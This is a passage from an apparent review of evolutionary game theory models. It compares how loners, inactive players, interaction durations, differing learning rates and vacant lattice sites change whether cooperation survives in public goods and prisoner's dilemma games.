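A player with an inherited probability or a fixed rule cannot learn from its own experience. *Defensive withdrawal or benefit radiation* (2025) uses the Bush–Mosteller model, a standard account of reinforcement learning, to describe how players decide whether to join a public goods game. Each player has an aspiration level, a payoff that it considers satisfactory. A player becomes more likely to repeat an action that earned more than this level and less likely to repeat one that earned less.

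A player's willingness to join changes throughout its life in response to its own payoffs. In the model of Aleta and colleagues, players compare their latest payoff with earlier ones, so a player with steadily low payoffs isn't disappointed, as it always would be with a fixed aspiration level.

Cooperation peaked when the aspiration level equalled the highest payoff a cooperator could earn. In a single standard game, this is r − 1, which a cooperator earns when everyone in the group contributes. A cooperator with this aspiration is disappointed by any group that contains a defector, and becomes less willing to join again.

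Cooperation has different causes on the two sides of the peak. At lower aspirations, cooperators' withdrawal from games forms barriers against defectors and limits exploitation. At higher aspirations, cooperators in clusters support one another more strongly, and the benefits help the clusters expand.

The second result is harder to explain by the learning rule alone. If players aspire to more than any cooperator can earn, a cooperator is dissatisfied even in a group made up entirely of cooperators, while a defector surrounded by cooperators may be satisfied. Something other than satisfaction must then keep cooperators together, and payoff comparisons between neighbours seem the most likely explanation.

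### Games that take time

In the models so far, a game takes no time, and everybody is free to play the next one. But an animal that has just fought must recover, and one that has caught prey must eat it before hunting again. *The ESS and replicator equation in matrix games under time constraints* (Garay, Cressman and colleagues, 2018) describes a theory in which every game makes both players unavailable for a while. It calls players who are free to play "active" and the others "inactive".

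An active player meets another player on average once per unit of time, and they play if both are active. A player with strategy i who plays against one with strategy j receives a payoff π_ij and is then inactive for an average time τ_ij. This time may include the game itself, recovery or handling food. Players inherit only their strategies, and the games they play determine how often they are active.

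Let x_j be the share of the population that uses strategy j, and a_j the fraction of these players who are active. Then

a_i = 1 / (1 + Σ τ_ij x_j a_j),

where the sum covers all strategies j. The numerator is the average time a player spends active in one cycle, and the denominator is the length of the whole cycle. Strategies compete on their payoff per unit of time:

W_i = a_i Σ π_ij x_j a_j.

In the models in this section, a depends on the player's strategy and on everyone else's, whereas in models of imposed inactivity the modeller chooses its value.

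### A prisoner's dilemma in which defecting takes too long

Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff so that its partner gains 3, and any game with a defector keeps both players busy three times as long as a game between two cooperators.

| Own move | Partner's move | Payoff | Time inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
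| Defect | Defect | 0 | 3 |

Apart from the differing lengths of the games, this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In a population of cooperators, 62 per cent are active at any moment, and each earns 0.76 per unit of time. A lone defector earns 3 from every game but is active only 35 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.65 per unit of time and disappears. If every game took as long as one between cooperators, the defector would earn 1.15 and spread.

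Cooperation is stable in this example, but so is defection, because a lone cooperator among defectors loses money in every game. Defectors take over unless more than about 84 per cent of players are cooperators. Longer games with defectors can therefore protect cooperation once it is established, but they don't explain how it begins.

The time it takes to find a partner also matters. In Křivan and Cressman, in *Interaction times change evolutionary outcomes* (2017), players who finish a game immediately find new partners. Strategy 1 then resists strategy 2 if

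π₁₁/τ₁₁ > π₂₁/τ₁₂,

that is, if players of strategy 1 earn more per unit of time from one another than an invader earns from them. With the payoffs above, this requires games with a defector to last more than 1.5 times as long as games between cooperators. When players have to wait for partners, as in the model of Garay and colleagues, these games must last more than about 2.3 times as long. Waiting takes up part of everyone's time, so a longer game reduces a defector's income by a smaller proportion.

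Games with defectors may not take longer. A defector who takes the benefit and leaves may well be free sooner than two cooperators who finish a job together, and time constraints would then favour defection. Theory can be used to work out the effects of a given pattern of durations, but finding out which pattern a real activity has requires observation.

### Cooperators who stay together

Repeated games offer a more natural reason for interactions to differ in duration. If players can leave their partners, a cooperator will leave a defector after one round, while two cooperators have reason to stay together. Cressman and Křivan (2018) note in *Bimatrix games that include interaction times alter the evolutionary outcome* that this pattern arises whenever players can choose whether to continue, because a cooperator is always the better partner. Long interactions are an advantage here because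 players receive payoffs in every round.

Suppose that two cooperators stay together for an average of τ rounds, that all other pairs split after one round, and that single players pair up again at once and at random. In each round, a cooperator pays c and gives its partner b. A cooperator then earns as much as a defector when the fraction of its rounds that it spends with cooperators is greater by c/b than the same fraction for a defector. With Křivan and Cressman's equations for how pairs form and split, the largest possible difference between the two fractions is

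(√τ − 1) / (√τ + 1).

Cooperators can therefore persist only if τ is greater than [(b + c)/(b − c)]². With b = 3 and c = 1, they have to stay together for more than four rounds on average.

If they stay for nine, a stable mixture contains about 90 per cent cooperators. Cooperators spend 93 per cent of their rounds with other cooperators, while defectors spend only 60 per cent with cooperators, and both earn about 1.79 per round. This mixture forms if cooperators make up more than about 10 per cent of the population at the start, and otherwise cooperators die out.

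Defectors never disappear, however long cooperators stay together, because a lone defector finds a new cooperator to exploit in every round. It earns 3 per round while the cooperators earn 2. This result depends on the assumption that players find new partners instantly. If searching took time, defectors would lose the most, because they have to look for a new partner after every round.

In this version of the model, everyone always has a partner, so nobody is inactive. Time still matters because cooperators who are busy with one another aren't available to defectors.

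### Other games with time constraints

Ordinary evolutionary game theory is the special case in which all interactions take equally long. Broom and Krivan (2020) add that it assumes pairs form much faster than players collect payoffs. Changing the durations also affects the predictions for games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with each other and give way to hawks. If a fight costs each animal less than half the value of the resource, the classic model predicts that everyone becomes a hawk. Křivan and Cressman found that a mixture of hawks and doves can also be stable if fights last long enough. When a fight costs a quarter of the resource's value, their formula requires fights to last about 3.9 times as long as other encounters.

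Cressman and Křivan extended the theory to games between an owner and an intruder. In the classic game, it is never stable for both to behave as doves, because each can do better by fighting. This outcome becomes stable if an encounter between two doves takes less than half as long as one between a hawk and a dove.

Some activities keep only one of the two players busy after they part. In *Reducing courtship time promotes marital bliss*, Cressman and Křivan (2020) distinguish animals that are looking for a partner, those in a pair, and those that are single but not yet ready to pair again. In their model of parental care, a male can stay with the female or desert her. A deserted female has to raise the offspring alone before she can mate again, while the male can look for a new partner at once. She is inactive because of her partner's strategy, but she remains in the population and keeps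 her own strategy. When courtship is short, a mixture in which most males stay with their partners becomes stable, and almost all starting populations evolve toward it as courtship time approaches zero. A population in which males desert and females mate without courtship is also stable.

### Stability when availability varies

Biologists often look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. If everyone in a population uses an ESS, any rare alternative earns less and disappears. In ordinary games between pairs, an ESS is also a stable point of the replicator equation, so a population that starts nearby moves towards it.

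An ESS may be a mixed strategy, such as cooperating 80 per cent of the time. In an ordinary game, a population in which everyone does this is equivalent to one in which 80 per cent always cooperate and the rest always defect. When games take time, the two can differ, because players meet only those who are active. At the dividing line in the example above, 84 per cent of the population cooperates, but 89 per cent of the active players do, since defectors are busy more of the time. Garay and colleagues show that a population of pure types is in equilibrium when the average strategy of its active members matches the ESS.

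They also prove that for games with two strategies, such a mixture is stable under the replicator equation if and only if it corresponds to an ESS. Predictions for cooperators and defectors therefore don't depend on which definition of stability a modeller uses. With any number of strategies, a pure strategy that does strictly better against itself than any alternative does against it is stable under both definitions.

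Garay and colleagues conjectured that a mixed ESS might be unstable when there are three or more strategies. *Example for a dynamically unstable ESS and a periodic orbit* reports such a case, in which the population can also cycle endlessly. The example must involve at least three strategies, because a mixed ESS has been proved stable for two. A game with cooperators, defectors and loners has three. If playing it keeps people busy for different lengths of time, proving that a mixture resists every rare newcomer isn't enough to show that the population will settle there.

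## What changes when a loner is replaced by an inactive player

Turning a loner into an inactive player in a simulation takes only a few changed lines of code. The table gives the rules those lines set for loners, two kinds of inactive player, and empty sites, which are unoccupied places on a lattice or in a group.

| | Loner | Inactive player of Xia and colleagues | Inactive player in *Temporal Interaction and its Role in the Evolution of Cooperation* | Empty site |
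|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it earn? | σ | 0 | σ if an active group member contributes, otherwise 0 | Nothing |
| What do its partners earn? | σ in a pair; in a group, the pool divided among fewer | The same as if it had played | The pool, less the allowances, divided among fewer | Nothing in a pair; in a group, the pool divided among fewer |
| Can others copy it? | Yes, and they become loners | No | Yes, and they become cooperators or defectors | No |
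| Can it copy others? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do imitators take over the absence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| What ends the absence? | Copying a cooperator or defector | The next random draw | The next random draw, or the daily schedule | A birth or a player moving in; on a fixed lattice, nothing |

Replacing a loner with the inactive player of Xia and colleagues changes five rules at once. The only rule that stays the same is that the player can copy others. If cooperation then rises or falls, the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

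### One absent hub

The following example doesn't come from any of the papers. It uses the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5 and the copying rule of Xia and colleagues, in which the probability of copying a better earner is the payoff difference divided by the product of b and the larger of the two players' neighbour counts.

A cooperating hub has ten neighbours, six of them cooperators. One of its defecting neighbours is linked only to the hub and one other cooperator. The payoff difference between the hub and this defector is therefore divided by 10 × 1.5 = 15.

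| The hub is | Hub earns | Defector earns | Result when the lower earner compares itself with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active cooperator | 6 | 3 | Defector becomes a cooperator with probability 0.2 |
| Inactive, but its partners still collect from it | 0 | 3 | Hub becomes a defector with probability 0.2 |
| Inactive, and its partners get nothing from it | 0 | 1.5 | Hub becomes a defector with probability 0.1 |
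| A loner with σ = 0.5 | 5 | 2 | Defector becomes a loner with probability 0.2 |
| Inactive and unable to update | 0 | 3 | Nothing changes |

The same probability of 0.2 produces a new cooperator, a new defector or a new loner, depending on the rule.

Xia and colleagues' inactive hub risks becoming a defector in every round it misses. If each of its four defecting neighbours earns 3, the hub has a 40 per cent chance of comparing itself with one of them and then a 20 per cent chance of copying it, which gives an 8 per cent chance of becoming a defector per round. Over ten missed rounds in a row, if nothing else changes, that chance rises to about 57 per cent.

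A loner hub has a different effect. It collects σ from every link, so it earns 5, nearly as much as it would by cooperating. It therefore remains almost as influential as before, but neighbours that copy it now become loners too. Cooperators are no safer from this than defectors. A cooperator linked to the hub and to one other cooperator earns 1.5, and becomes a loner with probability 0.23 when it compares itself with the hub.

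The loner hub is also slow to return. A neighbour with four links or fewer can't earn more than 5 while one of them leads to a loner, so only one with more links can bring the hub back into the game. An inactive hub returns at the next favourable draw, though perhaps as a defector.

If neighbours could copy an absent hub's strategy, as they can in the lattice public goods game of *Temporal Interaction and its Role in the Evolution of Cooperation*, they would adopt its cooperation without changing when they themselves take part. Copying a loner would have the opposite effect, because they would adopt its non-participation.

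### Does absence matter in a well-mixed population?

Xia and colleagues give no derivation for their claim that activity patterns don't matter in well-mixed populations, but it is easy to check for pairs. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let everyone be active with probability a. By their rules, an active player collects from absent partners too, so a cooperator earns ax per game on average and a defector earns abx. The defector's lead is a(b − 1)x, or a²(b − 1)x if both players have to be present. Both are positive for every a above zero, so absence slows the spread of defection but doesn't stop it.

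The argument holds only if activity is independent of strategy. Suppose b = 1.5, and cooperators play 90 per cent of the time but defectors only 50 per cent. For every cooperator they could meet, cooperators earn 0.9 on average and defectors 0.75, so cooperators take over. Playing more often can help cooperators because no payoff in the weak prisoner's dilemma is negative. If cooperators had a negative payoff against defectors, playing often would hurt them in a population of defectors.

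*Evolutionary game dynamics with non uniform interaction rates* (2006) covers two-strategy games in general. When the two strategies already coexist, or when each excludes the other, unequal interaction rates only move the equilibrium. When one strategy dominates, unequal rates can create two mixed equilibria, which allows cooperators and defectors to coexist in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators die out if their share starts below the equilibrium with fewer cooperators, and above it the population moves to the equilibrium with more.

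The claim fails when absences shrink the group, even if everyone is equally active. If each of the N people invited turns up with probability a, each co-player is missing with probability 1 − a, so the defector's advantage F(z) from the loner model becomes F(1 − a). In the next table, N = 5, r = 3, and people who are absent or turn up alone earn nothing.

| Activation probability | Defector's advantage | Who takes over | Average payoff per invitation afterwards |
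|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.20 | Cooperators | 0.24 |
| 40% | −0.12 | Cooperators | 0.70 |
| 50% | −0.04 | Cooperators | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.06 | Defectors | 0 |
| 80% | 0.25 | Defectors | 0 |
| 100% | 0.40 | Defectors | 0 |

The threshold, about 0.54, is the same as when cooperators and defectors inherit equal rates of taking part. Just below it, the population earns about 1 per invitation, half of what five reliable cooperators would earn. When players take part less often, cooperation is safer, but there are fewer games to profit from.

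With loners, the same parameters produce a cycle, because the cooperators' success in small groups draws loners back into the game. With inactive players, selection changes the shares of cooperators and defectors but not a, so nobody joins when cooperators earn well, and one strategy takes over permanently.

The two models also respond differently to changes in the game. In the loner model with σ = 1, raising r from 3 to 4.5 more than doubles the share of defectors at the equilibrium. If everyone is instead active half the time, cooperators take over at both values of r. Raising σ produces more cooperators in the loner model but has no effect in the inactivity model if inactive cooperators and defectors receive σ equally often. Someone who used loners to represent people with unreliable transport would therefore wrongly conclude that a better public good attracts free riders, when it would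 only make cooperation more secure.

These results depend on the rule for partners' earnings. If a group divides its pool as though the absent players were there, as the pairwise rule of Xia and colleagues would suggest, an investor gets back r/N of their own contribution however many players take part, and absence again does not affect which strategy wins.

### An allowance paid from the pool

In *Temporal Interaction and its Role in the Evolution of Cooperation*, inactive players receive an allowance from the pool as soon as an active member contributes, which makes it harder for cooperation to begin.

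Suppose that N = 5, r = 3, the allowance is 0.5, and only two people turn up. If neither contributes, both earn nothing. If one contributes, the pool is 3, the three absentees take 1.5, and the contributor is left with 0.75 after investing 1, a loss of 0.25. If the other person contributes too, that person's payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.25. When three to five people turn up, the first contributor loses even more, so in a well-mixed population a rare cooperator does worse than the defectors at every level of activity.

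Once cooperators are common, nearly every group has someone else who triggers the allowances, and the threshold of 0.54 applies again. If people are active less often than that, either strategy can resist the other when it is common. For example, when people are active 40 per cent of the time, cooperators win under the replicator equation only if they start at more than about 60 per cent of the population. Without the allowance, they would win from any starting share.

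*Temporal Interaction and its Role in the Evolution of Cooperation* also approximates how the share of cooperators changes under weak selection. The change depends on the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors among active players, weighted by 1 + a, and the same difference among inactive players, weighted by 1 − a. Inactive players are included because others can copy them. In a well-mixed population, the difference among inactive players is zero, because inactive cooperators and defectors collect the same allowances. On a lattice it usually isn't zero, because cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours and so collect allowances more often.

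### Players who learn more slowly

An inactive player who can't copy others misses both games and chances to learn. Several models separate these effects by letting everyone play every game while some players change strategy less often.

Szolnoki and Chen (2020), in *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, start from the prisoner's dilemma with loners on a square lattice. They choose one strategy and multiply its users' probability of copying anyone else by a constant below 1. One might expect the reluctant strategy to become more common, because its users hold on to it for longer. Instead, the main winner is the strategy that normally replaces it:

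- If cooperators are reluctant to change, defectors become more common.
- If defectors are reluctant, loners become more common.
- If loners are reluctant, cooperators become more common.

The equations for cyclic dominance with fixed replacement rates explain only part of the simulation results. When defectors replace cooperators more slowly, the equations predict fewer loners and more cooperators and defectors. In the simulations, loners and cooperators both declined, and only defectors increased. The equations let each strategy replace only one other, but under the Fermi rule players sometimes also switch in the opposite direction, and reluctance slows switches in both directions.

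The pattern holds only while all three strategies survive. With a temptation of 1.1 and very reluctant cooperators, loners died out and cooperators coexisted with defectors, which they couldn't do at that temptation if everyone learned at the normal speed. Szolnoki and Chen found the same response in a cycle without loners, made up of conditional cooperators, ordinary defectors and defectors who give up some payoff to hide their intentions.

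A modeller might add inactivity to a game with loners, and make defectors inactive more often and unable to learn while inactive. The missed learning alone would then raise the number of loners, even if the defectors lost no income while inactive.

Learning speeds can also differ between individuals regardless of strategy. Masuda (2008), in *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, divides a well-mixed population into fast and slow learners who play the same games and copy one another. With a single learning speed, a population playing the standard rock-paper-scissors game circles its mixed equilibrium forever, as it does in the public goods game with loners. Masuda proves that any difference between the two speeds makes this equilibrium attract the population.

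The proof assumes that players occasionally copy someone who earned no more than they did. Without such mistakes, fast and slow learners could settle at different mixtures of strategies, and the theory would determine only the two groups' combined shares of each strategy. Masuda's simulations of the public goods game with loners also show smaller oscillations. Smaller oscillations matter most in small populations, where wide swings eliminate strategies by chance.

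If some players are absent more often than others and can't learn while they are out, their absences should dampen the loner cycle. The effect of Xia and colleagues' inactive players would be harder to predict, because they keep learning while inactive and are more likely to change strategy than if they had played.

### Hubs that seldom change

In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024) modelled a situation similar to the last line of the hub example, in which the absent hub can't update. Every player in their network model takes part throughout, but each reconsiders its strategy at its own rate. For networks of about 100 players with six neighbours on average, they calculated how large the benefit of cooperation must be, relative to its cost, for selection to favour it.

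When all players updated equally often, scale-free networks needed the highest ratio of the four kinds of network tested, and lattices the lowest. When a player's update rate was inversely proportional to its number of neighbours, the order reversed, and scale-free networks needed a ratio below 6, the average number of neighbours. When hubs updated more often than other players, scale-free networks did even worse than with equal rates.

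Meng and colleagues explain this with two linked stars, each a hub with its own followers. Cooperation has to spread to one hub, then to its followers, then to the other hub and finally to that hub's followers. A cooperating hub that often reconsiders its strategy will probably copy a defecting follower before the first cluster is complete, whereas one that seldom reconsiders keeps cooperating long enough for its followers to copy it.

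Update rates affect cooperation through Q, which is how many more cooperating neighbours a cooperator has than a defector. If players have k neighbours on average, cooperators have the advantage when the benefit times Q/k exceeds the cost. Q is 1 when everyone updates equally often, which gives the known rule that the benefit must exceed k times the cost. Hubs that update slowly raise Q above 1, and hubs that update quickly lower it.

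These results help separate the possible reasons why absent hubs harm cooperation. In the model of Xia and colleagues, absence makes a hub more likely to change strategy, which harms cooperation. In *Temporal Interaction and its Role in the Evolution of Cooperation*, absent hubs can't change strategy at all, so interrupted learning is unlikely to be why cooperation fails on scale-free networks. The comparison isn't exact, because Meng and colleagues use each player's average payoff per neighbour, which removes the advantage hubs gain from playing many games.

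### Empty places that payoffs fill

Empty places can shrink groups just as loners do. *Ecological public goods games* (Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli, 2008) replaces the loners of the well-mixed model with vacant space. If a share z of places is vacant, then when someone tries to gather N players, each place is empty with probability z, so the defector's advantage is the same function F(z) as before.

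Births and deaths change the amount of vacant space. Cooperators and defectors all die at the same rate. They reproduce at a rate equal to z times the sum of their payoff and a baseline birth rate, because offspring need a vacant place. If q is the share of cooperators among the living, then

dq/dt = −z q(1 − q) F(z).

Apart from the factor z, this is the loner model's equation for the share of cooperators among participants. Defectors earn little, so when they are common, births fall, space becomes vacant and groups shrink until cooperators do better than defectors. Cooperators earn more, so the population grows and defectors gain again. The number of vacant places changes with payoffs, like the number of loners and unlike the number of inactive players, although vacancies don't spread by imitation.

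Hauert (2006), in *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, points out that if the death rate adjusts to keep population density constant, the dynamics reduce to the ordinary replicator equation. In the public goods game, z is then fixed, and the sign of F(z) determines whether cooperators or defectors take over. The calculation is the same as for players who are active with probability 1 − z.

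When the density can vary, the outcome depends on the baseline birth rate. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli give an example with N = 8 and a baseline birth rate of 1:

- With a death rate of 0.8, defectors can survive on their own and fill 20 per cent of the places. Cooperators die out when r is below about 2.55, coexist with defectors up to about 7.10 and take over above that.
- With a death rate of 1.2, defectors can't survive without cooperators to exploit, and the whole population dies out when r is below about 2.37. Cooperators and defectors can coexist between that value and about 6.53, and above it cooperators can take over.

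Cooperators can eliminate defectors even when r is below N, because deaths always leave some places vacant and groups are rarely full. In the loner model, a population made up only of cooperators has no loners to keep groups small, so defectors can always return when r is below N.

The other difference is that the population can go extinct. A population of loners still earns σ, and the first few cooperators to appear can restart the game. Vacant places earn nothing and have no offspring. With the higher death rate, a population that starts too small dies out even if it consists only of cooperators, because they rarely find anyone to play with.

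Hauert and colleagues also found stable cycles when the baseline birth rate was zero, but only for groups of up to eight and in a small range of r. The cycles disappeared at a baseline rate of 1, and a rate of zero is unrealistic because a badly exploited cooperator would then have a negative birth rate. The loner model, by contrast, has closed cycles for every r between 2 and N.

Other ecological details can also change the result. Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019) found in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* that random and strategy-dependent variation in group size both favour coexistence. According to *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025), what looks like a prisoner's dilemma can end in coexistence if cooperators have a higher intrinsic growth rate than defectors. A model that omits these growth rates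 would predict that cooperators disappear.

### Loners and empty sites on the same lattice

Canova and Arenzon (2018), in *Risk and interaction aversion*, include both loners and empty sites in one model. They suggest treating an empty site as an agent who never interacts, earns nothing and never changes. This is in effect a player with zero activation probability who can neither copy nor be copied. A player receives σ from a neighbouring loner but nothing from an empty site.

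Players on a square lattice play the weak prisoner's dilemma with σ = 0.3. When the lattice is full, loners die out only if b is below about 1.013. This threshold changes little when up to about 30 per cent of the sites are empty. But when 35 per cent are empty, loners die out at every b up to about 1.5, and the share of cooperators is almost the same as in a simulation run without loners.

This is surprising because defectors are common there, and loners normally replace defectors. Canova and Arenzon attribute it to the shape of the occupied area. When players fill fewer than about 59 per cent of the sites, the occupied area breaks up into separate clusters. Just above that density it is still connected, but its many holes and thin bridges give loners too little support.

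So in a lattice with many permanent gaps, loners can die out and no longer protect cooperators. As b rises further, loners survive again, and so do cooperators, which had also died out. If players can move into empty sites, all three strategies coexist even at densities below 59 per cent.

### Which rule fits which case

The loner model describes someone who leaves a joint enterprise for a steady alternative that others can see and imitate, such as a farmer who leaves a cooperative harvest for paid work. If the model fits, more people should stay away when free riders are common, and fewer when groups do well. If attendance doesn't respond this way, the loner model is probably wrong for the case, even if many people stay away.

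Absences caused by illness, shift work or unreliable transport call for inactive players, but the modeller still has to decide what absentees earn and whether they learn. A club member who pays by standing order but doesn't come for a month resembles the inactive cooperator of Xia and colleagues, since the others benefit from the payment and the absentee gets nothing. A team member on sick leave, paid out of the team's earnings, is closer to the allowance rule. Whether absentees should be able to change strategy depends on whether people behave differently when they return, which attendance records alone can't show.

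*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) describes how the software for an online experiment handles inactive participants. Before the game starts, the software removes players who don't press a button within 20 seconds. During the game, it asks anyone who hasn't touched the interface for more than 50 seconds to confirm their presence, and gives them 30 seconds to respond. It also removes players who are offline for more than three stages. A removed participant is more like an empty site than an inactive player in the models, because they cannot return.

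People can also stay out of one part of a game while affecting the rest of it. In *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), the public resembles loners in that it doesn't help to enforce the rules against those who break them, but it also penalises the people who do. When only the public and the defenders of the rules are present, the public wins, whereas loners lose to cooperators when only those two are present. If a modeller represented this public as loners, the model would show the defenders recovering by themselves once the rule-breakers had gone.
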